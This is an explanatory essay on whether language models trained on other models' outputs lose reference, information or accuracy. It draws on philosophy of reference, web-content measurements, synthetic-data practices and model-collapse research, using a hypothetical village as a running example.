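# Does training on other models' outputs weaken what a model's representations are about?

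## What the question means and how models come to learn from models

Language models are computer programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. People wrote nearly all of that text until the end of 2022, but a growing part now comes from other language models, because people publish model-written pages on the web and laboratories generate training text on purpose. A model trained on such text learns some of what it knows about the world through another model, or through a chain of them. The question is whether this weakens the connection between the model's words and internal states and the things in the world they stand for.

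### What it is to be about something

The word "Everest" stands for a mountain. Philosophers call this relation reference, and the mountain is the word's referent. A state inside a head or a machine can also stand for something. Here, a "representation" is an internal state of a model, or a word it produces, that stands for something.

A language model's internal states come from training on one task, predicting what comes next in a text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) outlines the process. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer updates the vectors with information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical weights to raise the probability of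 the token that actually came next. The vectors in the middle layers take whatever form helps the prediction, and no engineer decides what they should stand for.

The grounding problem is the question of why such vectors would be about anything outside the text. A person who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would go in a circle from symbol to symbol, and a model that has only processed text seems to be in the same position. One common reply is that people wrote the text as they did because of how the world is, so the world influences the model through the text. This reply relies on the authors being human, so it needs to be re-examined when the author is another model.

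Representing a thing takes more than being influenced by it. Millière and Buckner list two conditions on which many theories agree: the state must reliably carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information in what it does next. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies, and sometimes bees, set off a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees and could never be mistaken. To allow for mistakes, most theories say that what a state is about depends on what it is supposed to detect, given the history of evolution or learning that produced it.

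### Three things that could weaken

Imagine a village called Varnley, described on three web pages by people who have been there: a county gazetteer entry, a parish council page and a walker's diary. A reader can learn from them that Varnley stands on the east bank of its river, that the bridge has five arches, that the school has 31 pupils, and that villagers call the spring above the church the Cold Lady. A first model learns from these pages. People use it to write travel guides and quiz questions, which they put online. A second model learns about Varnley mostly from those, and a third learns from the second model's outputs.

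The third model's word "Varnley" could come to refer to something else, or to nothing. Suppose there is a larger town called Varnleigh thirty miles from the village, and somewhere along the series of models the two are confused, until all the output about "Varnley" describes the town. It is disputed whether the name would still refer to the village. There is a good case that it would on the causal-historical theory, which holds that a name refers to the thing at the origin of the chain of uses through which a speaker learned it.

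Information about the village could also shrink while the referent stays put. Information here means how far a text or a state varies with the facts, and it has a measure, the bit. Suppose half the villages along the river stand on the east bank and half on the west, and a model answers the question "which bank?" for each. Write *X* for the true bank and *Y* for the answer. The answers then carry

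I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

bits, which is the uncertainty about the bank before hearing the answer, less the uncertainty that is left afterwards. Before the answer it is one bit. A model that is right about every village removes all of it, so its answers carry the full bit. A model that is right nine times in ten, equally often for each bank, carries only 0.53 of a bit. And a model that answers "east" every time carries nothing, although it is right about half the villages, Varnley among them.

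The same sum shows why information and accuracy need separate names. A model that always swaps the banks is never right, but its answers still carry the full bit of information, because anyone who knows about the swap can undo it. Accuracy, meaning the truth of what a model says about a thing, can also fail when the world changes. If the school closes, each later model that answers "31 pupils" gives a stale answer, one that was true when an earlier generation learned it but is now false. It does so because the earlier models passed the number on unchanged. A model can, however, stay accurate by becoming vague. "Varnley is a small village by a river" is true and is about Varnley, but it would also fit several hundred other places.

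### Lineages and model collapse

The three models form a lineage, a series in which each model, or generation, learns partly or wholly from its predecessor's outputs. Outputs used as training data are called synthetic data. Fresh data are new training data from people or instruments in contact with the world. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, describes the mixture with one number, *f*, the fraction of generation *t* + 1's training corpus that is fresh. The remaining 1 − *f* consists of samples from generation *t*. The fresh fraction may be far lower for an obscure subject than for the whole corpus, since model-written pages about Varnley soon outnumber three human ones.

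Le also distinguishes two ways a lineage loses knowledge. The copies may get worse while the world stays the same, or they may be exact while the world changes. Losing the name of the spring after two generations would be an example of the first, and the 31 pupils are an example of the second.

Most of the public discussion uses the term model collapse, which roughly means a loss of quality or variety over successive generations of models. Researchers disagree on what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Three concern a model's average error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or rise without limit from one generation to the next. Another concerns how quickly extra data improve a model. The other four concern the shape of the output: variety shrinks towards nothing, whole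 kinds of real data vanish or blur into each other, rare cases disappear, or the model starts to produce things real data would not contain.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that trained an image generator repeatedly on synthetic data and saw its error double by the fifth round and then level off. The team called this collapse because it counted any rise in error as collapse. A second team looked at the same graph and saw no collapse, because it counted only an error that grows without limit.

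Reference does not appear in any of the eight definitions. Losing rare cases is mainly a loss of information, inventing content is mainly a loss of accuracy, and average error combines the two. Blurring one kind of data into another comes closest to confusing Varnley with Varnleigh, but that definition describes the output and leaves open what a name in it refers to. So finding that a lineage has or has not collapsed is not enough to establish whether "Varnley" still names the village.

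### Model-written pages on the web

Laboratories take much of their training text from the web, which now includes text written by models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detection programs over 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimated the rate of false alarms from pages published before 2022, when there was hardly any model-written text, and the rate of misses from texts of known origin, then corrected for both. They found that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Among English pages, the figure was 32.8 per cent. The overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

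Other counts give different numbers. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. The study used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, but it reported the detector's raw results without correcting for the pages it misses. Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages and weighted their sample differently. It is unclear how much of the gap each of these choices explains, but a threefold difference is a reason to treat any single figure with caution.

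Both counts cover the whole web, including old pages. Bestvater and colleagues estimate the share at over a third for pages published since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing firm Graphite counted only new English-language articles and lists and found that about half were written mainly by models, a share that has barely changed since early 2025.

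Varnley's pages would be in the group of websites with the highest share of model-written or model-edited text. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how much other well-connected sites link to them. In the least-linked group, largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5 per cent of pages contained such text, compared with 11.6 per cent in the most-linked group.

Some human input remains on this route. Somebody asked for the page, perhaps supplied facts for it, and chose to publish it. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, told Communications of the ACM that before posting a chatbot's text, people weed out what is false or makes no sense. This filter depends on what the person knows, so a travel writer who has never been to Varnley will notice a garbled sentence but not a wrong number of arches.

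### Text that laboratories generate on purpose

In rephrasing, a model rewrites a human document in another form. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model turned web documents into Wikipedia-style articles. The new versions averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source collection. A version little more than half as long will often leave out details, such as the local name of a spring.

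Rewriting can also add details. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Yandex's Alice AI Team, 2026) illustrates its method with two sentences about Saint Petersburg: Peter I founded it in 1703, and it remained the capital until 1918. One rewrite gives these facts to a guide on a riverboat passing the Peter and Paul Fortress. Another turns them into a question and answer about the century of the founding, and leaves out 1918. The fortress is real, but the original sentences don't mention it. A model that has learned a great deal about Saint Petersburg can add it safely, whereas an extra landmark in a rewrite of the gazetteer's entry on Varnley would be a guess.

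When a model rewrites a document for training, the new text contains the source's information about the world, minus what the model omits and plus what it adds. Training on such text can still help a model learn more. In a small test by the Yandex team, a model trained on repeated copies of encyclopedia pages scored 59.5 per cent on questions about them. Replacing the copies with rewrites added 2.3 points, while using a mixture of copies, rewrites and questions added 6.9. The synthetic text therefore helped most when the human text was kept. The team also found that many useful pages never reach the rewriting stage. Only 35 per cent of the web pages that helped to answer its test questions were in the final corpus, because the collection had missed the others or a filter had removed them.

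The volumes run to trillions of tokens. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that one round of rephrasing web pages with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. If all the synthetic tokens went into the 20-trillion-token mix prepared for the largest model, they made up about two-fifths of it.

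Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher, and doesn't require a source document. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes it from model collapse, which it describes as unfolding over many rounds. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the practice in detail. The team collected about 250 million mathematics problems and had two models from other laboratories, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write solutions, which produced about 1.2 trillion tokens of training text. Little human input remains in this text. It comes only through the problems, over 80 per cent of which were generated by computer procedures, and through whatever the teachers had earlier learned from people. The teachers' habits also appear in what they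 write. GPT-OSS-120B ended 73 per cent of the programming tasks it wrote by wishing the solver good luck, and the team had to remove the phrase.

The K2 Team did not check the mathematical solutions against reference answers. It argues that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps and notation, so the error is ordinary noise. This is plausible for teaching a method, but less so for teaching an isolated fact about a place, because the sentences around a wrong number of arches do nothing to correct it.

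A model can also learn from its own outputs after they have been scored. In the later training of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the model attempts tasks in a closed computing environment, with a search engine or with a simulated user. A verifier scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The input from the world is the verifier's check and whatever the environment returns. For example, a program runs or fails, and a search returns pages that somebody wrote. But this input covers only what the checks test. For its writing exercises the team used small programs that count words, letters and paragraphs, and such a program would pass a false description of Varnley if it had the right number of words.

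Together, these methods supplied about 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the shared *K2-Horizon* pretraining corpus. The true synthetic share is probably higher. The generated categories alone make up 44.8 per cent of the mix from which the team derived its final one, which is enough to account for the 10 trillion. The web category also includes public data from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, and about three quarters of the Nemotron web tokens the team kept are synthetic. Few developers publish enough detail to make even this rough estimate possible.

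NVIDIA's collection also links laboratories that otherwise work separately. It supplies about 70 per cent of the corpus of *Motif 3* (2026), and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the collection's web portion among the main updates to the English data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists synthetic sets that NVIDIA has since added to improve factual recall and the handling of moral scenarios. Actual lineages therefore branch and rejoin, whereas the models in the Varnley example form a single line. If Qwen3-30B-A3B had miscounted the arches when it rephrased the gazetteer's entry, several later models from different organisations could all give the same wrong number, and their agreement would not be evidence that it was right.

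## How a name's referent passes from one model to the next

The gazetteer's compilers, the parish council and the walker call the village Varnley because people before them did. The philosopher Saul Kripke based his account of names on this kind of transmission in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), and the causal-historical theory of reference grew largely out of that account. If the account applies to models as well as people, a series of models, each trained on the last one's outputs, could get nearly everything about the village wrong and still refer to it by name.

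### How people pass a name on

Kripke was arguing against an older view, which he found in Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whatever fits the description its user connects with it. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), illustrates the problem with an example modelled on Kripke's. Martha has lived somewhere so remote that she has never heard of Barack Obama. The first person to mention him to her is a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If Martha then repeats the claim, asks whether it is true, or asks who Obama is, she is talking about Obama, although the one thing she has heard about him is false. Some philosophers still defend the older view by changing which description counts, but examples like this persuaded many to look outside the speaker's head for what determines a name's referent.

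Kripke's account has two steps. Somebody first fixes the name to a thing, either by pointing at it or by describing it. Other people then learn the name from those who already use it and pass it on, which is called reference borrowing. In Kripke's example, a man hears the name of the physicist Richard Feynman in the market place. He has forgotten who he heard it from and could not tell Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, but he still refers to Feynman because the chain of speakers leads back to Feynman. Kripke requires each borrower, on first picking up the name, to mean to use it for whatever the person who passed it on used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit a pet aardvark lacks this intention and starts a new chain.

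The account also covers words for kinds of thing. Kripke imagined people naming gold by picking out some samples and applying the word to whatever substance nearly all of them were. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in the 1970s, and *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) retells two of his examples. In the first, the liquid in the rivers of Twin Earth, a planet otherwise like ours, looks and tastes like water but has a different make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids because their use of the word began with different liquids. In the second, a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "beech". This is a mistake, so the word must still refer to beeches. Putnam's explanation is that ordinary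 speakers defer to experts, and use "beech" for whatever the experts use it for.

### Whether a model can join the chain

Mandelkern and Linzen begin with ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student who has read one short and mistaken article, texts the same sentence. Only Luke has said something about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so his beliefs cannot explain why the word "Peano" refers to Peano. It refers to him because of its history, which runs from Peano through other speakers to the article.

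A model that learned from the same article has received only a string. But people have used that string to refer to Peano, and Luke cannot see that history either. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's isolation from the world does not prevent its words from referring. They do not claim to have proved that the words do refer, because the model would also have to belong to the speech community in the right way. If belonging requires an intention, they argue, it can only be a minimal one, as implicit as a small child's, to use the word for whatever it stands for in the community. They leave open whether models have this intention.

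Koch tries to do without the intention, and assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names without thinking about whom they got them from, so later use requires only that the speaker doesn't decide to use the name differently. Learning a name takes more, because something has to make the new use continue the old one. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that pretraining does it in models, by adjusting the model to reproduce the way words occur in its text. Kripke wanted his condition to exclude cases like the aardvark, and a system that cannot produce such cases meets that purpose without the intention.

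Koch's conclusion is about the words in a model's output, and he leaves aside whether the model itself refers to anything, as a person does. He notes that the continuity depends on how developers happen to build models, since they could train one to depart from human usage. Within those limits, he extends the result from names to kind terms such as "gold" and "tiger", and to social terms such as "money".

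### One link further

Both papers are about models that learned from human text. Neither takes the next step, to a student that learned from a teacher's text, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. Suppose the student met the name "Varnley" only in quiz questions that the teacher wrote. The student's word refers to the village if these five premises are true:

1. In the three human pages, "Varnley" refers to the village.
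2. Pretraining on those pages led the teacher to reproduce the existing use of the name, and this preserved its referent.
3. The name appears in the quiz questions because of that learned use, and not as a new coinage or a chance string of letters.
4. The student's training leads it to reproduce the use of the name in the quiz questions.
5. A word in a training text can pass on its referent, if it has one, whether a person or a model produced it.

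Few people would deny that the human pages are about the village, and Koch argues for the premise about the teacher. The premises about the quiz questions and the student's training are matters of fact, and they are plausible for most of the methods laboratories use to train models on synthetic text. Distillation on output probabilities copies the teacher's use of words even more closely than ordinary pretraining does. Training against a verifier's score is different, because it rewards whatever passes a check, whether or not it matches existing use. But the model has usually learned the name before this training begins, and on Koch's account the name keeps its referent unless something gives it a new use. A reward could do that, for instance if a simulated game gave points for using "Varnley" as the name of a castle.

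The last premise is the most open to dispute. Koch says that the training text matters because people wrote it, and their uses of a name are links in a chain that leads to its bearer. Being human explains how the writers became links, but a borrower needs only a link, human or not. If the teacher's use of the name has become one, the student can get the referent from the quiz questions, as the teacher got it from the gazetteer. Someone who accepts Koch's view of the teacher and rejects this would have to hold that a model can receive a referent but cannot pass it on. That is hard to reconcile with what people already do. A tourist who first reads of Varnley in a chatbot's travel guide, and then asks at the station for the bus to Varnley, is asking about the village.

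The same reasoning applies when a third model learns the name from the student. None of the premises depends on how many links came before, so if every link preserves the referent, a chain of fifty preserves it as fully as a chain of two. "Aristotle" has passed through some 2,300 years of speakers, scribes and translators, and nobody thinks it refers to him any less now. Information and accuracy can still be lost along the chain. The fiftieth model may place Varnley on the wrong bank and give its bridge three arches, and these claims are false because the name still refers to the village.

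A longer chain gives more chances for a link to fail. If each link preserved the referent with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of *n* links would preserve it with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent a link, that is about 61 per cent after fifty links. A longer chain therefore makes a name less likely to have kept its referent, but a name that has kept it refers no less strongly. On Kripke's account few things count as a failure, since a link can hold even when the speaker has false beliefs about the bearer. The British philosopher Gareth Evans objected that a name can change its bearer without anyone intending it to.

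### Objections to the first link

The best-known objection to this approach is a thought experiment by the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller. As Koch recounts it, a very intelligent octopus eavesdrops on people on land until it can imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly. It has never been on land and cannot connect the word to coconuts, so Bender and Koller deny that it knows what the word means. Koch replies that this requires speakers to be able to identify what a word refers to, as the old description view did. Martha would fail that test for Obama, and most people would fail it for elms. Mandelkern and Linzen add that Bender and Koller were asking whether a system could learn what words mean from their form alone. The octopus may well have a poor grasp of coconuts even though its word is still about them. A second octopus that listened only to the first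 would be no worse off by the objection's standard, since the first had never touched a coconut either.

A more direct objection is that what a word means depends on what the speaker intends. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) describe a woman, Sita, who sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. It is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, so her own intention must have settled which kind of bat she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions and that their outputs therefore mean nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen reply to this sort of worry that the surrounding words, or the model's internal vectors, can show whether "kiwi" is the fruit or the bird. That explains how a word gets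 one of its meanings rather than another, but it doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that the model's words have any meaning in the first place.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do allow one kind of case where the content comes from someone else. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said it, the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported. They consider such cases rare among people. Something like this would be normal for a model that has only ever copied a name, but they also deny that deference could replace intentions in a model.

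Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), argues that history alone cannot settle what a word refers to. An explanation of why "water" refers to one thing rather than another must cite something true only of the first. History can distinguish H2O from XYZ, because only H2O was present when people on Earth formed the habit of using the word, but it cannot distinguish H2O from oxygen, which was present wherever there was water. Deferring to chemists does not help much, since they also use "water" for the far from pure contents of a drinking glass, and even in the laboratory the purity they have in mind varies with the experiment. The name "Varnley" has the same problem, because whoever named the village was also in the presence of its church and its river, and the name's history leads back to all three.

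Kripke's two steps suggest a reply. Ostertag's difficulty is about how people fix a name to a thing, and whatever made "Varnley" the name of the village and not the church happened long before any model read about it. The teacher's word refers to the village and not the church because the gazetteer's word does, and training reproduced the gazetteer's use. This explanation has the form Ostertag asks for, since it cites something true of the village and false of the church. The same explanation works for the student's word, with the teacher's word in place of the gazetteer's.

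Ostertag also points out that in Kripke's account each speaker's intention to keep the reference connects the links in the chain, and that Kripke was careful not to describe how a name is passed on in causal terms. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if deference turned out not to be essential. He and Koch therefore disagree about whether a training process can take the place of an intention. Koch's argument depends on a reasonable interpretation of what the intention was for, but Kripke's text does not settle whether that interpretation is correct.

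Koch claims that developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds this implausible because models learn words as vectors based on statistics, which is not obviously how people learn them. A person who calls a beach ball red may also be looking at it, and a person who writes "sorry" may be apologising. These differences are real, but Koch's argument doesn't require models to use words exactly as people do. Martha uses "Obama" differently from Obama's friends, yet her use has the same referent. The argument requires only that training preserve the connection between the name and its bearer, which it could do while changing much else. Green considers a weaker wording, "largely the same way", and does not rule it out.

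Green reaches Koch's conclusion by a different argument. He can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with attention to its grammar but without knowing what it means, and his words still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled in the same shape would mean nothing. Green argues that because models are sensitive to grammar, their words have whatever meaning the language gives them. This also applies to "not", "every" and "must", which Koch's argument doesn't cover. Green's argument doesn't depend on who wrote the training text, so a student model's words have meaning just as its teacher's do, as long as its output stays grammatical.

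Baggio and Murphy argue in *On the referential capacity of language models* that the causal-historical theory fits only a narrow class of words. They argue that the history of "democracy" leads to a concept rather than a thing, if it leads anywhere. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a model has no location in the relevant sense. The theory has the same limits when extended to student models. It covers "Varnley" and probably "bridge", but it doesn't address "here".

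Baggio and Murphy also doubt that words refer at all, because they think people do the referring. They suggest that a model's text is *about* whatever it would be about if a person had produced it. On this view models don't refer, but students are no worse off than their teachers. A student's sentence about Varnley would pass their test as easily as the gazetteer's, because the test depends on what a person would have meant by the sentence, not on where the model learned the words.

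### Whether the text has to be human

Most of these objections, if they succeed, imply that no model's words refer, including those of the first model in a lineage. A view that ties reference to human authorship could be an exception, because it might count the teacher's words as meaningful but not the student's.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler comes close to such a view. He accepts that a program's messages can refer. When his bank sends an automatic email to "Samuel", the name refers to either him or his son, also called Samuel, depending on which of them filled in the form from which the bank's computers got the name. He denies that ChatGPT is connected in this way to the people in its training text, because training uses the text only as data on which words follow which, as someone might count the "and"s in a book of philosophy without caring what the philosopher meant.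 Wheeler concludes that the meaning comes from the designers, who built the system to give true and relevant answers, just as a thermostat's display indicates the temperature because its designers built it to.

Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's own description of its training, which can at most repeat what people have published about it. Describing how training works also doesn't settle whether it preserves what a name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), point out that a photocopier responds only to marks on paper, yet the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) sketches how a language model could do something similar. Each trained weight determines how strongly one number inside the model affects another, and through these weights, relations in the text come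 to affect what the model does. The model can then process "Paris" as a name for the French capital or for the town in Texas, depending on the words around it.

Lederman and Mahowald also argue against relying on designers' purposes to explain why a model's sentences mean anything. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds an identical model as a chatbot. If the designers' purposes supplied the meaning, only the chatbot's sentences would mean anything, which seems odd when both models produce the same sentences.

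Even if Wheeler is right, a long lineage of models does not obviously weaken reference, because every model in it has its own designers. He does grant that the past matters in one way, since a copy of ChatGPT that came together by pure accident, with no training on what people wrote, would produce sentences that are neither true nor false. Baggio and Murphy raise a similar case, a fluent model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. Both examples remove the human history altogether. A student trained only on a teacher's text still has that history through the teacher, so neither example shows that this extra step weakens reference.

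Lederman and Mahowald give the most useful account of what changes when a word is a further step from its source. A word has basic meaning when an agent, something with beliefs, desires and intentions, produces it directly. It has derivative meaning when it depends on a word with basic meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the name has basic meaning. The name in a printed copy of the biography refers to the poet derivatively, and so does the name on a photocopy of that page, even if the page blew into the photocopier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald develop the view that language models are like libraries and printing presses, and that everything meaningful in their output is derivative. They don't fully accept this view, mainly because models can also coin new names.

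Lederman and Mahowald's examples imply that derivation can be repeated. Their photocopy reproduces a printed page that is itself a copy, and its "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because an unbroken series of copies leads back to the biographer. They assume that a model's training text is largely human and that its words refer. For synthetic text, the second assumption needs an argument, and the reasoning about the photocopy applies here too, because the student's "Varnley" derives from the teacher's, which derives from the gazetteer's.

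A sentence can be meaningless even if the names in it refer. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words at random from its text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence means nothing, because the words came together by chance. They suggest that a model's sentences have derivative meaning if the model produces intelligible sentences *because* its training text was intelligible. Their rough test is whether the model would produce intelligible sentences if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish.

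A student can pass this test with its teacher's text as well as a teacher can with human text. The student's output then depends on human text too, because gibberish from people would have led to gibberish from the teacher and so from the student. A lineage whose output had decayed into jumbled words would fail the test, because it would no longer turn meaningful text into meaningful text. But each "Varnley" in the jumble would still be a copy of a copy of the gazetteer's word, so on this view even the most severe model collapse would destroy what the sentences mean before it destroyed what the name refers to. Similarly, if a page of the biography is photocopied repeatedly, the poet's year of birth may become unreadable, while his name still refers to the same man wherever it is legible.

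## How repeated sampling loses information about the world

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske named the Xerox principle: if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A carries the information that C. A photocopy of a photocopy, for example, carries whatever information the original page did. The principle depends on Dretske's strict definition, on which a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain. If a probability of 95 per cent were enough, two links could each reach 95 per cent while the chain as a whole fell below it. Information in Dretske's sense therefore passes along a chain only if every link preserves it.

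### What a chain of copies can carry

Language models are never that reliable, so a measure that allows for partial loss is more useful here. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the standard result, the data processing inequality. Let *W* be something in the world, *X* the data that people collect about it, and *Y* a text that a model produces from *X*. Then

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

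The text cannot carry more information about the world *W* than the data *X* did, because the text depends on *W* only through *X*. Anything else that affects the text, such as random sampling, is independent of *W*.

The two sides can be equal, as they are for the model that always swaps the banks of the river. The result also assumes that the model rewriting the gazetteer's entry has no other source of information about Varnley. If it has also learned from the parish council's page, its rewrite may carry more information about Varnley than the entry did, but no more than all its sources combined.

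Random errors do lose information. Suppose again that half the villages stand on each bank, and that each model in a lineage copies its predecessor's answer for every village, with a 5 per cent chance of miscopying each one. After *k* copies, an answer is right with probability (1 + 0.9ᵏ)/2, which allows for errors that cancel earlier ones.

| Copies | Answers that are right | Information left, in bits |
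|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 79.5% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 67.4% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 0.01 |

Information falls much faster than accuracy. After five copies, 80% of answers are still right, but nearly three quarters of the original bit of information is lost. The name's referent doesn't change, so the twentieth model's answer is still about Varnley even though it is little more accurate than a coin toss.

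### How a finite sample drops rare things

The 5 per cent was an assumption, and real errors have several causes. The simplest is that a teacher produces only a finite amount of text. An item that makes up a fraction *p* of the teacher's output is missing from *n* independent draws with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A word that occurs on average once in 30,000 tokens is missing from a sample of 30,000 tokens about 37 per cent of the time. If the word is missing, a student that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it without another source.

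Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long it takes to lose a word when each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output. If a word occurs λ times in the original corpus, the chance that it survives *k* generations is at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). They conclude that the number of generations before a word is lost is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus, so frequent words last a very long time.

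Repeated sampling tends to lose rare items. Suppose all three human pages about Varnley mentioned the five arches, and treat each mention as one item in the corpus. The fact would have about a 95 per cent chance of surviving one round, 61 per cent of surviving five and 40 per cent of surviving ten. The expected number of mentions stays at three throughout, but most such facts have vanished by the tenth round, so those that remain have on average more than seven mentions each. By chance, some obscure villages disappear from the text and others are mentioned more often.

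The same drift happens among competing answers to one question. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered a model that predicts the next token after a fixed context, such as "the number of arches in Varnley's bridge is". If *n* training examples continue that context, the chance that two draws from the model differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* each generation. With ten examples, it falls to about a third of its original value after ten generations. Eventually the model always gives the same answer, and the probability that it settles on a particular answer equals that answer's original share. If 80 per cent of the first texts gave five arches and the rest gave three, a lineage would have an 80 per cent chance of ending up always answering five and a 20 per cent chance of always answering three. Seddik and colleagues point out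 that *n* may be small for each context even when the corpus is huge, because there are so many contexts.

Quantities lose their spread in a similar way. Suppose a model learns the heights of church towers by fitting a Gaussian, or bell curve, to *n* examples. The usual method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Measuring from that mean gives the smallest possible average, so the estimate is, on average, only 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance. If each generation fits a new curve to 100 heights drawn from the previous curve, the expected variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value after 100 generations.

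Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, and Suresh and colleagues analysed the corrected version. The average variance over many lineages then stays constant, but only because a few lineages with a growing spread offset all the others. In any single lineage the spread still tends to zero, over a number of generations roughly proportional to *n*. In 25 simulated lineages with 100 samples per generation, the spread always shrank towards zero and the means settled at different values. Each lineage would end up describing towers of a single height, and that height would differ between lineages.

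### Errors that larger samples do not fix

A model can also be unable to represent the data it learns from. Suppose half the towers are about 15 metres tall and half are about 40. A single bell curve fitted to their heights peaks between 27 and 28 metres, where there are no towers. Collecting more examples would not fix this. The curve loses information because it blurs the two groups together, and it is inaccurate because it gives high probability to heights that no tower has. Training can add further errors by failing to find the best fit the model is capable of.

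Sampling settings also affect how much information is lost. Developers often generate text at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier. At temperature *T*, a model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.3, the model that gave five arches 80 per cent of the time and three arches 20 per cent of the time gives three only 1 per cent of the time. If its student learns those new proportions and also generates text at 0.3, it almost never answers "three".

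Lowering the temperature may improve accuracy, since the more common answer is often the right one. In principle it loses no information, because anyone who knew the temperature and the exact probabilities could reverse the calculation. But a student model learns from a finite sample of text and doesn't see the exact probabilities. If the rarer answer is missing from the sample, the student can't recover its original probability. A low temperature makes this loss much worse because it makes rarer answers less likely to be sampled.

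### The experiment that started the debate

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought these effects to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original data and often varies much less. They attribute both to errors that arise from finite samples, models that cannot represent the data, and imperfect training, and that compound over generations.

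Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in their main experiment. They first trained the model further on the real articles. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset and produced its own, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole experiment five times. Each generation started from the model already trained on the real articles, which they expected to make the damage milder than training from scratch would.

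The measure was perplexity on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original data, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original data, the increase was minor.

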